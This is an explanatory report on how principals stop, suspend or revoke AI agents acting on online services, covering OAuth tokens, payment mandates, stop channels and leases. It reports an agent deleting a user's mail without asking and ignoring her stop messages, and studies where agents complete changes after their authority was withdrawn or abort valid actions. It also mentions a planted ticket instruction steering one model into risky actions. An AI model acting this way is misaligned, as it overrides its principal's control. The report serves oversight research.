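# Revoking, suspending and confirming what AI agents do on online services

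## What does a principal hand over to an AI agent, and what controls does it keep?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions on online services on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. A service is the online system on which an action takes effect, such as a mail provider, a shop, a bank or a host for program code. The principal usually states a goal and lets the agent choose the steps, whereas in older automation a programmer fixes the steps in advance. Agents are now common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, covers 30 that its compilers judged both highly agentic and widely used.

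An agent needs permissions from its principal to act on a service. These permissions, with their limits and duration, are the agent's delegated authority. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) notes that for most of the internet's history, services could assume that the holder of an account was also the person operating it. The preprint is an economic argument about who should control agents' access to accounts, but its definition of delegation is useful beyond that question. The user must be able to withdraw the authority, the agent must remain her representative and not become a new account holder, and it may do only what she could do herself and has allowed. Zhang and Xu write that without the power to withdraw, delegation begins to resemble a transfer of the account.

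### Maria's agent

Maria, an invented customer, has an agent that handles her household purchases. It reads and sends her mail, uses her account at an online shop and pays with her card. When busy, it writes to a service once every 5 seconds by sending a message, changing an order or making a payment. It passes some work, such as chasing late deliveries, to a second agent run by another firm. One evening Maria notices an order she cannot explain and wants everything to stop.

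How much the agent can still do depends on the revocation delay, the time from her order until no service accepts an action under the old authority. At one write every 5 seconds, the agent can make about *d*/5 more writes during a delay of *d* seconds, which is 12 in a minute, 120 in ten minutes and 720 in an hour. Most may be harmless. The ones that matter are consequential actions, which change something outside the agent and are hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message.

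*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is an overview for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. It gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of requests within seconds. If stopping such an agent takes even five seconds, it could finish the whole job first.

### Three ways of handing over authority

Maria's mail, shop account and card illustrate three common ways of delegating. They differ in whether the service can distinguish the agent from Maria, which largely determines whether she can cut off the agent without also cutting off her own access.

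Maria's mail provider uses OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the sequence. The agent's software sends Maria to the provider's own login page, where she logs in and approves the access, so the agent never sees her password. The provider's authorisation server, which issues credentials, then gives the agent an access token, a string that stands for particular permissions over a particular period. The agent presents this token with each request, and the mail service checks it before responding.

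Access tokens are usually short-lived, so the provider may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent sends only to the authorisation server. When the access token expires, the agent exchanges the refresh token for a new one. This saves Maria from logging in again, but it also lets the agent keep renewing its access while she is asleep. A withdrawal has to deal with both tokens, and how quickly it takes effect depends on token lifetimes and on the revocation standards the service has adopted.

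The provider issued the token to the agent's software, so it can void that token without affecting Maria's own login. But according to South, services often log an agent's request in a form that can't be distinguished from the user's own. As a remedy, he describes a token that names both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends the same and shows how it would work in a company.

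In that example, the company's agent reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and makes small payments by itself. It holds separate, short-lived credentials for the document store, the purchasing system and the payment system. When an accounts clerk starts a session, the agent also receives a token identifying both the clerk and the agent. A sample rule allows a payment only if the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The company has thus granted specific permissions, and it can withdraw the one for payments without affecting the one for reading invoices.

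**A shared password or a logged-in session.** Maria's shop offers no such token, so the agent uses her account as she would. Either she gives it the password or it works in a browser where she has already logged in. OAuth's designers wanted to avoid password sharing. Hardt notes that a third party with the password gets overly broad access, and that the owner cannot shut it out without shutting out all the others, since changing the password locks out every program that relied on it. Signing out is not enough to stop an agent that knows the password, because it can log in again.

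The problem is worse with agents that operate a browser. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, contains an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to a US appeals court quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. Disguise may hardly be necessary, since South considers it nearly impossible to separate the actions of such agents from the user's.

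The same court lifted a preliminary ban on the assistant in August 2026. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court ruled on whether Amazon was likely to win under computer-misuse statutes, not on how a user stops her agent. Its reasoning is consistent with how the technology works, since the agent reaches the shop through Maria's session. If she and the agent share one browser session, the shop has no separate agent session to end.

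Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development that South describes, would partly fix this. The agent's platform would attach a cryptographic signature to the agent's web requests, so a shop that checked signatures could refuse signed requests from that platform on Maria's account and still serve Maria. The signatures wouldn't help the shop identify requests from platforms that choose not to sign.

A principal can hand over a **payment credential**, such as a card number, which works for whoever types it in. If the agent pays with the number Maria uses herself, neither the shop nor the bank can tell from the number alone which of them is paying, and blocking the card stops her own purchases too. If the bank issued a separate number for the agent alone, she could block that number and keep using her own.

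Newer payment protocols try to record what the buyer agreed to. South explains that in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's general instruction becomes a signed record called an Intent Mandate. When the agent finds something to buy, the user approves that specific purchase by signing a second record, the Cart Mandate. For tasks the user has authorised in advance, the agent may produce the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. These records are far better evidence of what the buyer agreed to than a card number alone. Withdrawing the agent's authority has to include revoking the Intent Mandate, because an agent that still holds a valid one may need no further approval to buy.

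South concludes overall that existing login and permission standards work well when one organisation controls the systems and the user is present, but fall short when tasks run for hours, cross between organisations or pass from agent to agent. Maria's arrangement has all three of these last features. Limits that looked safe for one agent can also fail when she uses a second. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey preprint (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), describes a user who wants one item and an agent that delegates the purchase to two others. Each of the two has permission to buy one item and stays within that limit, but the user gets two.

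### From proposal to settlement

Suppose the order that alarmed Maria is for a coffee machine. The agent first proposes the purchase, which means only that it has chosen this as its next step. It then prepares the order by filling the basket and entering the address and card details. If Maria has asked to approve purchases, it gets her approval before submitting the request. The shop processes the request and reaches the commit point, the last moment when a service can still stop an action from taking effect. Settlement follows, when the money moves and the parcel leaves the warehouse. Maria may get a refund later, but a refund is a new action that depends on the shop's cooperation.

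A service can miss a withdrawal made between approval and commit. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release, after which the owner revokes the only approval for it. The release itself hasn't changed, so a service that checks only for the right version will still publish it. To prevent this, the service has to check at the commit point that the release is still authorized as well as that the version is right, because a check made when the agent began preparing the release would predate the revocation.

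What Maria can prevent therefore depends on how far an action has got. Before the agent submits a request, the service can block it by refusing the agent's credentials. After submission, voiding the credentials does not by itself cancel the request, as Zhou and Zhang stress; the service processing it has to cooperate. An email is nearly final once submitted, because changing the agent's permissions cannot recall a message from its recipient. If a request to a shop times out, Maria and the agent may not know whether the shop took the order. Revocation blocks a second attempt, but someone has to ask the shop whether the first went through.

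### Stopping a task and withdrawing authority

"Stop" can mean several things, and the differences matter most to someone in a hurry.

| Order | What it ends | What survives | How work can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The running task, if the request succeeds | The agent's authority | Anyone able to start a task starts another |
| Suspension | Use of the authority, for the time being | The grant, under a block | The principal lifts the block |
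| Revocation | The authority itself, permanently | Effects that have already taken place | The principal makes a new grant |

Many of the controls in agent software belong in the first row. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, lets an operator pause, resume or stop an agent's session, and a stopped session can never restart. But these commands act only on the session, so the token from Maria's mail provider stays valid until it expires or the provider voids it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which examines the pause and cancel functions of agent frameworks, states that once the caller has seen the stop, no further effect of that run should occur. Even if a framework always met this requirement, the agent could still begin another run with the same permissions.

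Suspension is useful if Maria wants to find out whether the coffee machine was a mistake before she undoes a setup that took her an afternoon. Revocation makes more sense if she no longer trusts the agent or thinks someone has taken it over. She might also remove part of the agent's authority and leave the rest in place. In the Coalition for Secure AI's invoice example, security staff can switch off automatic payments so that each one needs a person's approval, while the agent carries on with its other work.

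Writers in the field use these words differently. In South, "revocation" means only voiding an agent's active credentials, and "de-provisioning" means permanently removing its identity and all its access. In this report, revocation means permanently withdrawing delegated authority, by whatever technical steps that takes.

### Notices and confirmations

The controls described so far depend on Maria knowing that something is wrong. A notice tells her what the agent will do or has done, such as "we have dispatched your coffee machine", and the action stands even if she doesn't reply. A confirmation is her approval of one stated action, which does not take effect without it. For example, the shop might hold the order until she approves that machine at that price.

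The principal can't confirm every action. At 12 writes a minute, she would be approving requests all evening, and South warns that people who face too many prompts start to approve them by reflex. Some actions have to go ahead within limits she set earlier, she should be notified of others, and a few should wait for her approval.

The message's path matters as much as its wording. Maria's agent has access to her email. If the shop emails her a link to confirm an order, the agent can follow the link. It can also delete a warning before she sees it. A separate channel is a path to the principal that the agent cannot read, write to or answer, so her inbox is not one. An app on her phone might be one if the agent has no access to the phone, and some protocols ask for approval on the user's own device.

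Maria needs three things from the firms involved. First, she needs a way to stop an agent that is always available, even when the agent is busy or has stopped responding. Second, her revocation has to take effect before the next consequential action, which may be less than 5 seconds away and may come from the second agent. Third, notices and confirmations have to reach her through channels that neither agent controls, or she may never learn that there was anything to stop.

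## Why is telling the agent to stop not enough?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, asked an AI agent to work on her overfull email inbox but to get her confirmation first. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that she had installed on her Mac mini. By her account, it started deleting mail without asking and kept going while she repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the Mac mini.

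Press reports rely on Yue's own post on the social network X, and they differ on the damage. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article, the agent deleted messages, and Yue posted screenshots of the stop requests it had ignored.

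Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, but her real inbox held far more. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a run exceeds that limit, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a summary, a step known as compaction. Yue believes the summary dropped her instruction to ask first, and that the agent then went back to doing what it had done in the test inbox. This is a guess, but a plausible one. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that memory in many agents is fragile or missing altogether.

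Compaction would explain why the agent didn't ask, but not why new messages telling it to stop had no effect. They may have waited in a queue while the agent finished a series of deletions, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. A more obedient model would fix the problem only in the second case.

Both of Yue's controls were text instructions to the program that was deleting her mail. Nothing in her account suggests that the mail service received either one. It would have received deletion requests from software with valid access and carried them out. Reaching the computer let her end the run, but ending it did not revoke the agent's access to her mail.

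Relying on an instruction also gets riskier as a run gets longer. Anadkat says a system that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, it gets through all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an agent that follows a rule such as "ask me first" before 99% of deletions has about a 13% chance of following it before all of 200. Compaction makes the risk higher than this calculation suggests, because an instruction that drops out of the summary is missing for every later deletion.

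### What a stop control promises

Developers have a stronger option than a chat message. Most agents run on a framework, a software library that repeatedly calls the model to get its next step and then carries it out. Frameworks offer approval gates, which pause the agent before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it, and functions that cancel a run or end it after a time limit. These controls are program code, so they should work whether or not the model retains its instructions.

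*Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, tests whether they do. It sets out four promises that such controls imply:

- While a run is paused for approval, none of the actions subject to that control takes place.
- An action that the person rejects never takes place.
- When a run resumes after a pause, no action takes place twice.
- Once the person or program that ordered a cancellation or set a time limit has seen the run stop, no further action of that run takes effect.

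Here, an action "takes place" when it passes the commit point, such as when a mail system accepts an email for delivery. An agent can keep computing during a pause without breaking any of these promises.

No framework explicitly guarantees all four. The preprint's author infers them from function names, documentation and advice to developers. For example, LangGraph, one of the frameworks tested, describes its approval function as a way to pause the whole workflow. The author calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which are bugs.

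### Six frameworks tested without a model

The first set of tests used no language model, because stop controls belong to the framework and a model would only have added randomness. Each test was the smallest workflow that could show one particular failure. Instead of sending real mail or payments, the workflow wrote an entry in a log, which showed when an action had happened and how many times. The author decided before each run what would count as a failure, and got the same verdicts in at least three separate computing environments.

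In the table, "yes" means that the failure occurred.

| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | An action ran twice after resuming | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | No |
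| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval gate before actions | No result | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | No, but the action took effect after the deadline |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column matters most, because it covers actions the person thought she could still prevent. Suppose Maria's agent decides in the same step to buy a new coffee machine, which needs her approval, and to cancel the repair of the old one, which doesn't. When her phone shows the purchase request, she declines it. By then the agent has already cancelled the repair, so she has no working coffee machine.

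This happens because of how frameworks schedule work. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and at the start of each round it launches every ready branch in parallel. An approval gate suspends only its own branch. The next round can't start until someone decides, but the other branches in the current round still finish, including the one running the cancelled repair. In every failing test, the second action finished before the framework returned control to anything that could deliver a decision, so a faster answer from Maria wouldn't have helped.

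The other frameworks schedule work differently. LlamaIndex passes events between steps, Microsoft's framework sends messages to several components at once, and the OpenAI kit runs several tool calls from one model response. But they all let a neighbouring action run while another waits for approval. LangGraph's designers could prevent this by making every action in a round wait for the approval, but they would lose the speed that parallel branches provide.

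The author generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate in a random place, to check that the result didn't depend on hand-picked examples. All 577 actions that shared a round with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 actions due in a later round on parallel branches ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own branch.

The last of these figures is reassuring, because it shows that the gate in LangGraph did hold back the actions placed behind it. Whether the other 577 count as failures depends on what people expect a pause to do. A developer who wanted one particular action to wait got that, but a principal who sees "waiting for your approval" will probably assume, wrongly, that the agent is waiting. Developers can reduce the risk by putting a gate in front of every consequential action, but they have to identify all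 of those actions in advance.

### Actions that repeat or arrive late

Both versions of LangGraph resume a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If the step charged Maria's card and then asked her to approve the delivery date, her approval would cause a second charge. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI kit keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it.

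Whether cancellation works depends on implementation details that users can't see. Frameworks often run slow tools on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that leaves the main program free to do other things. When someone cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the thread, but the thread continues and its action takes effect. All five Python frameworks failed in this way. Cancellation worked in the three that were also tested with asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt partway. In LangGraph.js, it failed even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript cannot interrupt such code once it has started.

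The harm from a late cancellation is usually small. According to the preprint, it is limited to the one action already in progress, so a working cancel button would have saved most of Yue's mail. The harm is more serious if that action is a large payment.

Time limits produced the most varied results. The OpenAI kit rejects a time limit on any tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline, lets the action take effect and only then reports that time ran out. These differences suggest that some of the failures are avoidable. In testing, Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that developers might adopt as a remedy, prevented repeated actions but still let a neighbouring action run during an approval pause. Its documentation doesn't suggest that it would prevent this.

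### How often does this happen with real models?

A framework can let a neighbouring action through only if the model proposes it together with another action. To measure how often models do this, the author wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools. GPT-4o called the consequential tool alongside a lookup in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

He then ran three tasks likely to produce this pattern through LangGraph with four models. The consequential action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%).

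| Model | Runs in which the action went ahead during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model proposed the combination, the action went ahead. The experiment's design made this almost automatic, because the workflow put the consequential action on a branch beside the pause. The useful result is how often models propose such a plan, which depends heavily on the tasks and models chosen. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024.

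The pattern was much rarer in work that the author hadn't designed for the purpose. He recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a shop and an airline. In 71 of these turns the model called a tool that changes something, and it never combined that call with a harmless lookup. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Claude never made more than one change in a turn, but GPT-4o did in 9 of the 52 turns in which it changed something.

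Some jobs invite several actions at once, such as releasing software and announcing it. The author gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two consequential actions, and it issued both together in all 500 runs. He chose the jobs because they needed two actions, but such jobs aren't unusual. The benchmark's reference solutions require at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. Hostile text can also lead a model to issue actions together. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction, GPT-4o produced the risky combination in 95 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

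Evidence from actual use is thinner. The author found 13 public reports from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex that show a stop control failing. Six are about repeated actions, five about several approvals pending at once, and two about cancelled work that kept running. None describes an action that went ahead while a person was deciding. That failure is well established in tests but unconfirmed in actual use, though users may not notice when it happens. The tests also leave out hosted products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. It asks for confirmation before consequential actions, but it runs on OpenAI's own machines, where outsiders can't instrument it.

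### Cancelling a task that another agent is running

To cancel work that Maria's agent has passed to the other firm's agent, someone has to send a message to that firm's software. The protocol and the firm determine what effect the message has.

In the 2025 versions of two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, a cancellation is a request. Under MCP, the side that no longer wants a result sends a cancellation message. The receiver should stop working, but it may disregard the message if it has already finished or can't cancel that piece of work. It doesn't reply to the message, so the sender may never find out which of these happened. Under A2A, one agent asks another to cancel a named task. The second agent tries, but the specification doesn't guarantee success. It returns either the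 task's current state or an error if it can't cancel the task. Both protocols change often, so other versions may differ.

A protocol probably couldn't promise more, because Maria's agent can't halt a program on another firm's computer, and only that firm can tell whether a message to the courier has already gone out. Even when the firm truthfully reports that the task is cancelled, the program may have acted before the cancellation. *Stop Means Stop* also notes that MCP's authorisation rules cover who may use which tool, but not whether an action may go ahead while a run is paused or cancelled. A developer has to add that check.

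### Telling the model that its authority has gone

A message to the model might still help a lot if the model reads it in time and acts on it. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models, four of them much newer than GPT-4o. His preprint is the only source for these results.

The study used 18 invented tasks, each requiring a lasting change on a test service. The agent's instructions explicitly allowed the change only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which the owner had given it, still held. When the agent's first call to prepare or make the change returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions, such as the version of the record to be altered.

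The agent then worked under one of three conditions. In the silent condition, it got no signal. In the notice condition, the result of the preparation step included a factual message about the change. In the status condition, it was told nothing but could use a tool to check whether its authority still held. Each model had 36 runs per condition in which the service did not check for authority, so only the model could prevent an unauthorised change. A separate program judged whether each change was authorised, using only the services' records.

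The table counts unauthorised completions, meaning runs in which the agent finished the task through a change it no longer had authority to make.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
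| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider, Anthropic, refused many requests under its cybersecurity rules, and the table covers only the runs that were answered. Those runs may not be typical of the rest.

Some failures in the silent condition were unavoidable, because the agent can't detect that Maria has withdrawn an approval if nothing it can read shows the change. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through tools the agent already had for other purposes. GPT still finished without authority in 8 of those 14 cases, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered. The models had received a valid approval earlier and often failed to detect that it no longer applied.

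Notices greatly reduced unauthorised completions. With notices, the three strongest models had one in 95 runs. Qwen had 15, but in 12 of those runs it had sent the change together with the preparation request, before any notice could reach it. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared matched pairs of silent and notice runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the owner's change and the notice arrived before any write reached the service. In these pairs, Qwen's unauthorised completions fell from 14 to 3 out of 22, so even a small model usually heeded a notice that came in time. Gemma's fell from 32 to 8 out of 32, and timing can't explain the remaining 8 because those notices also arrived before any write.

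The status tool, which let agents check whether they still had permission, was much less effective than telling them the permission had gone, because most models seldom used it. GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in 12, and its total fell only from 30 to 22.

### What a notice to the model can't guarantee

The study tested notices under favourable conditions. The rule was in the agent's instructions, the notice came with a tool result that the model was about to read, and no run allowed more than 16 requests to the model. Yue's agent, by contrast, was working through a large inbox, may have lost its instructions, and received her messages through a chat. The study doesn't show how well a notice would work in a case like hers.

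The true failure rates could also be higher than the observed ones. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 10% for Sonnet, which failed in 0 of 36 runs, and to about 14% for GPT, which failed in 1 of 36. These intervals assume that the runs were independent, which is doubtful because they share 18 tasks. A failure rate of a few per cent might be acceptable for rescheduling deliveries, but it would be hard to accept for payments from an account whose owner has just told the agent to stop.

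Models can also be too ready to stop, and a model that refuses good approvals isn't much use even if it never acts on a bad one. In a separate experiment, Santos-Grueiro showed each model a record of a pending action and the result of a validity check, then asked it to commit or abort with no chance to investigate. Sonnet and Gemma committed none of the 215 actions that the check had flagged as invalid, and GPT committed 4. But GPT also aborted all 54 valid actions, while Sonnet aborted 32 and Gemma 29. Qwen committed all 54 valid actions, but also 207 of the invalid ones. The forced choice probably exaggerates the models' caution, since a real agent could check again.

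A better model can't act on a withdrawal of permission that comes after the last thing it reads. Santos-Grueiro adapted three τ-bench tasks so that the customer's permission disappeared at that point, immediately before the agent's first change. With no check at the service, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma each made the unauthorised change in all three of their runs. The benchmark gave all 12 runs full marks because it scores only whether the database ends up in the right state. When the withdrawal came earlier and the models saw a notice of it, none of them made the change.

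A principal should still make sure her agent hears about a withdrawal. A notice takes little effort, strong models nearly always respect it, and an agent that knows it has lost its authority can look for a permitted way to finish the job. In the service study, GPT completed 11 of 36 runs with proper authority after a notice, compared with 3 in the silent condition.

A notice telling the agent to stop can affect only what the model has yet to decide. If Maria's agent sends three orders at once and she revokes its authority a moment later, the notice will reach the model after all three orders have been sent. The shop can still refuse them if it checks her authorisation when it commits each order.

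## What makes a stop channel always available?

A shop can refuse orders from Maria's agent only if her decision to stop reaches the shop or something else that can block the agent. The path her decision takes is the stop channel. She might not use it for a year and then need it within seconds, probably when something is already wrong with her agent, her phone or her account.

### A path around the agent

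A stop channel must not depend on anything the agent runs on or controls. If the agent itself has to carry out the stop, Maria depends on the program she has just stopped trusting. If the model has to read the order, the order can get lost on the way, as may have happened to Summer Yue's messages. A message queue delays the order even when the model would follow it. With 40 tasks ahead of it at 5 seconds each, a stop order takes 200 seconds to reach the front, and the agent writes to services 40 times in that period. A button on the computer where the agent runs fails when that computer freezes or an intruder takes it over.

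Replit, a platform where people build software with an agent, documents two ways to stop an agent that keeps repeating itself. The user first presses Stop in the agent's panel, then opens a command line, separate from the agent's chat, and types a command that ends the workspace's main process. The command line is useful if the chat has stopped responding. But both methods run through Replit's site, so an outage there could disable both.

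The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which lets customers connect an AI agent to their trading accounts, enforces spending limits on its own servers, where neither the agent nor the customer's prompt can change them. If the customer sets her limit to 0, the servers refuse the agent's new orders, whatever state the agent is in. Coinbase also warns that clearing a chat or deleting the agent's instructions for using the exchange doesn't revoke its access. To revoke it, the customer has to end the connection in her account's security settings.

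### Stopping with less proof than restarting

Maria confirms her logins on her phone. If a thief takes the phone, she can't log in to stop the agent, and the thief may be giving it orders. A password reset by email wouldn't help much, because the agent can read her inbox.

A service can solve this by accepting weaker proof of identity for a stop than for a restart. Maria could keep a stop code on paper and give it over a borrowed phone. Banks already take calls about lost cards, and European payment law requires them to keep a channel open for blocking cards. Weak proof is acceptable for a stop because an impostor who can only suspend the agent gains little. They can waste Maria's time, but they would have to be able to restart the agent to spend her money.

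The stop code should do nothing except suspend the agent. Services usually freeze an account after a few wrong guesses, but freezing the stop code would let any stranger disable it by entering wrong codes. A long code makes a freeze unnecessary. A program that tried 1,000 twelve-digit codes a second would take about 16 years on average to find Maria's.

Coinbase protects the restart well. In November 2026 it added an automatic stop, which halts an agent's trading when the customer's portfolio loses more than a percentage she chose. Only she can then turn trading back on, in the Coinbase app. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*, a password and two-factor authentication protect these settings, so the agent can't change them. The same login also protects the manual stop, so a customer who has lost her second factor can't set her limit to 0 until she recovers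 the account or finds another route.

One objection is that an easy stop invites false ones. A former partner might find the code in a drawer, or a rival might freeze a trading agent while prices move. The usual reply is that a suspension can be reversed, so a false stop costs far less than a missed one. If an unnecessary pause costs Maria $5 in delay and failing to stop a misbehaving agent costs her $500, she should pause the agent whenever she thinks the chance of a real problem is above about 1%.

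This reply is weaker when timing matters. Lifting a suspension restores the agent's authority, but concert tickets may have sold out in the meantime. If a pause costs Maria $100, the break-even chance rises to about 17%. In trading, an agent suspended after buying one asset but before selling another may leave its principal with a risk she never meant to take.

Coinbase deals with the trading problem by exempting order cancellations and the closing of positions from its spending limits. An agent with a limit of 0 can therefore still reduce its principal's risk. However, the exemption also lets a confused or hijacked agent close a good position at a bad moment.

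For most accounts, it seems reasonable to let someone suspend an agent with weak proof but require a full login to revoke or restart it. The service should also notify the principal of every stop through a channel the agent doesn't control, so that she can replace an abused code. Repeated false stops can still do harm. A firm whose agents answer customers all day has more to lose from them than Maria does, and might reasonably ask for somewhat stronger proof before a suspension.

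### Seeing that the stop worked

After Maria gives the order, she needs to know whether the service has received it, whether the service now refuses the agent's requests, and which actions got through before then. If she sees only a "stopped" label, she may not be able to tell these apart. If a service takes 30 seconds to apply an order, the label could appear while the agent still has time for six more writes.

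The information has to come from the services, because the agent may be wrong or unreachable. *Stop Means Stop* found frameworks that reported a timeout for an action that later took effect. A good display for Maria would list each service separately. It might show that her mail provider has blocked the agent since 21:04:12, that the shop has received her order to stop but not yet applied it, and that the second agent's operator hasn't answered. The display should mark the operator's status as "unknown", so that Maria knows she has to try something else, such as blocking her card.

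### The arithmetic of availability

Engineers express availability as the share of time a system works. A channel with 99.9% availability is down for 0.1% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 8.8 hours. If Maria needs the channel at a random moment, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down.

A second channel helps enormously if it is independent. The chance that two such channels are both down is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which comes to about 32 seconds a year. But suppose that the channels are an app and a telephone line, and that both look Maria up in the same login service, which is available 99.95% of the time. That service is down for about 4.4 hours a year, and both channels are down with it. In general, if each channel fails for a fraction *u* of the time by itself and the shared service for a fraction *s*, both channels are unavailable for

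*s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*²

Here *u* is 0.001 and *s* is 0.0005. One channel behind the login is unavailable for about 13.1 hours a year. Two are both unavailable at the same time for about 4.4 hours a year, almost all because of *s*. A third channel behind the same login would reduce Maria's time without a working channel by only about 32 seconds a year.

Stop channels can share dependencies that are harder to spot than a common login. The app and the telephone line might use the same data centre or receive the same faulty software update. If such common causes account for even a tenth of each channel's downtime, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. A paper stop code that works without the normal login can therefore be more useful than another button in the app.

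Annual averages also reveal little about how long one outage lasts. OpenAI's *Subset of Batch API jobs stuck in finalizing state* (2025) records an incident of about 12 hours. It affected only some batch jobs, which customers submit for later processing, and didn't involve stopping agents. But a stop channel outage of that length would equal the downtime allowed over about 16 months at 99.9% availability. According to OpenAI's status page, its availability figures are aggregates over all customers and models, so an individual customer's experience may differ. A principal would want the availability figure for the stop function itself.

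Even that figure may be too optimistic, because stop requests can cluster. If a faulty update makes thousands of agents misbehave on the same evening, thousands of principals will try to use the stop channel at once.

### Authority that runs out by itself

Two good channels can still fail at the same time, so designers have to decide what a service does when it can't check whether an agent is still authorized. A service that fails closed refuses the action, while one that fails open allows it, so anyone who can disable the check can let the agent act without authorization.

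A lease applies the same idea to time. It is a grant of authority that lapses unless something renews it. With a 60-second lease, Maria's arrangement could work like this:

1. A lease server that the agent doesn't control issues a permission that expires in 60 seconds.
2. Every 20 seconds, the server replaces it with a new 60-second permission, unless Maria has ordered a stop.
3. The shop checks the expiry time at the commit point of each action, and refuses the action if the time has passed.

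Suppose Maria's stop order reaches the lease server just after a renewal, and the connection between the server and the shop then fails. The shop never receives a stop message, but it still refuses the agent within 60 seconds because the lease expires. This limit has to allow for clock error. If the shop's clock is 2 seconds behind the server's, the lease lasts 62 seconds.

The agent may request its own renewals, as long as something else decides whether to grant them. A short-lived access token can serve as a lease if the authorisation server refuses to issue another after a stop.

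A lease doesn't help if Maria's stop order never reaches the lease server, because the server will keep renewing it. To cover that case, she has to do some of the renewing herself, for example by tapping a button each morning to allow the agent another day's work. If she falls ill or loses all her devices, the agent's authority ends within a day. The two kinds of lease work well together because the daily one limits how long the agent can work without her approval, and the 60-second one allows a quick stop.

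Leases and failing closed both interrupt agents that nobody wanted to stop. If the lease server has 99.9% availability and its outages are long, agents that depend on it lose up to 8.8 hours of work a year. With short leases, even brief outages can interrupt an agent. In the example, an outage of less than 40 seconds never does, because at least that much of the current lease remains. A 10-minute lease could keep the agent working through an outage of nearly 10 minutes, but Maria might then have to wait 10 minutes for a stop to take effect. Frequent renewals also add load to the server. A million agents that each renew every 20 seconds send 50,000 requests a second.

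Designers can limit the disruption from an outage by requiring a current lease only for consequential actions. Maria's agent could then keep comparing coffee machines during the outage while its payments wait. I expect most principals would accept that for purchases, but an agent selling shares in a falling market is a harder case because waiting is itself risky.

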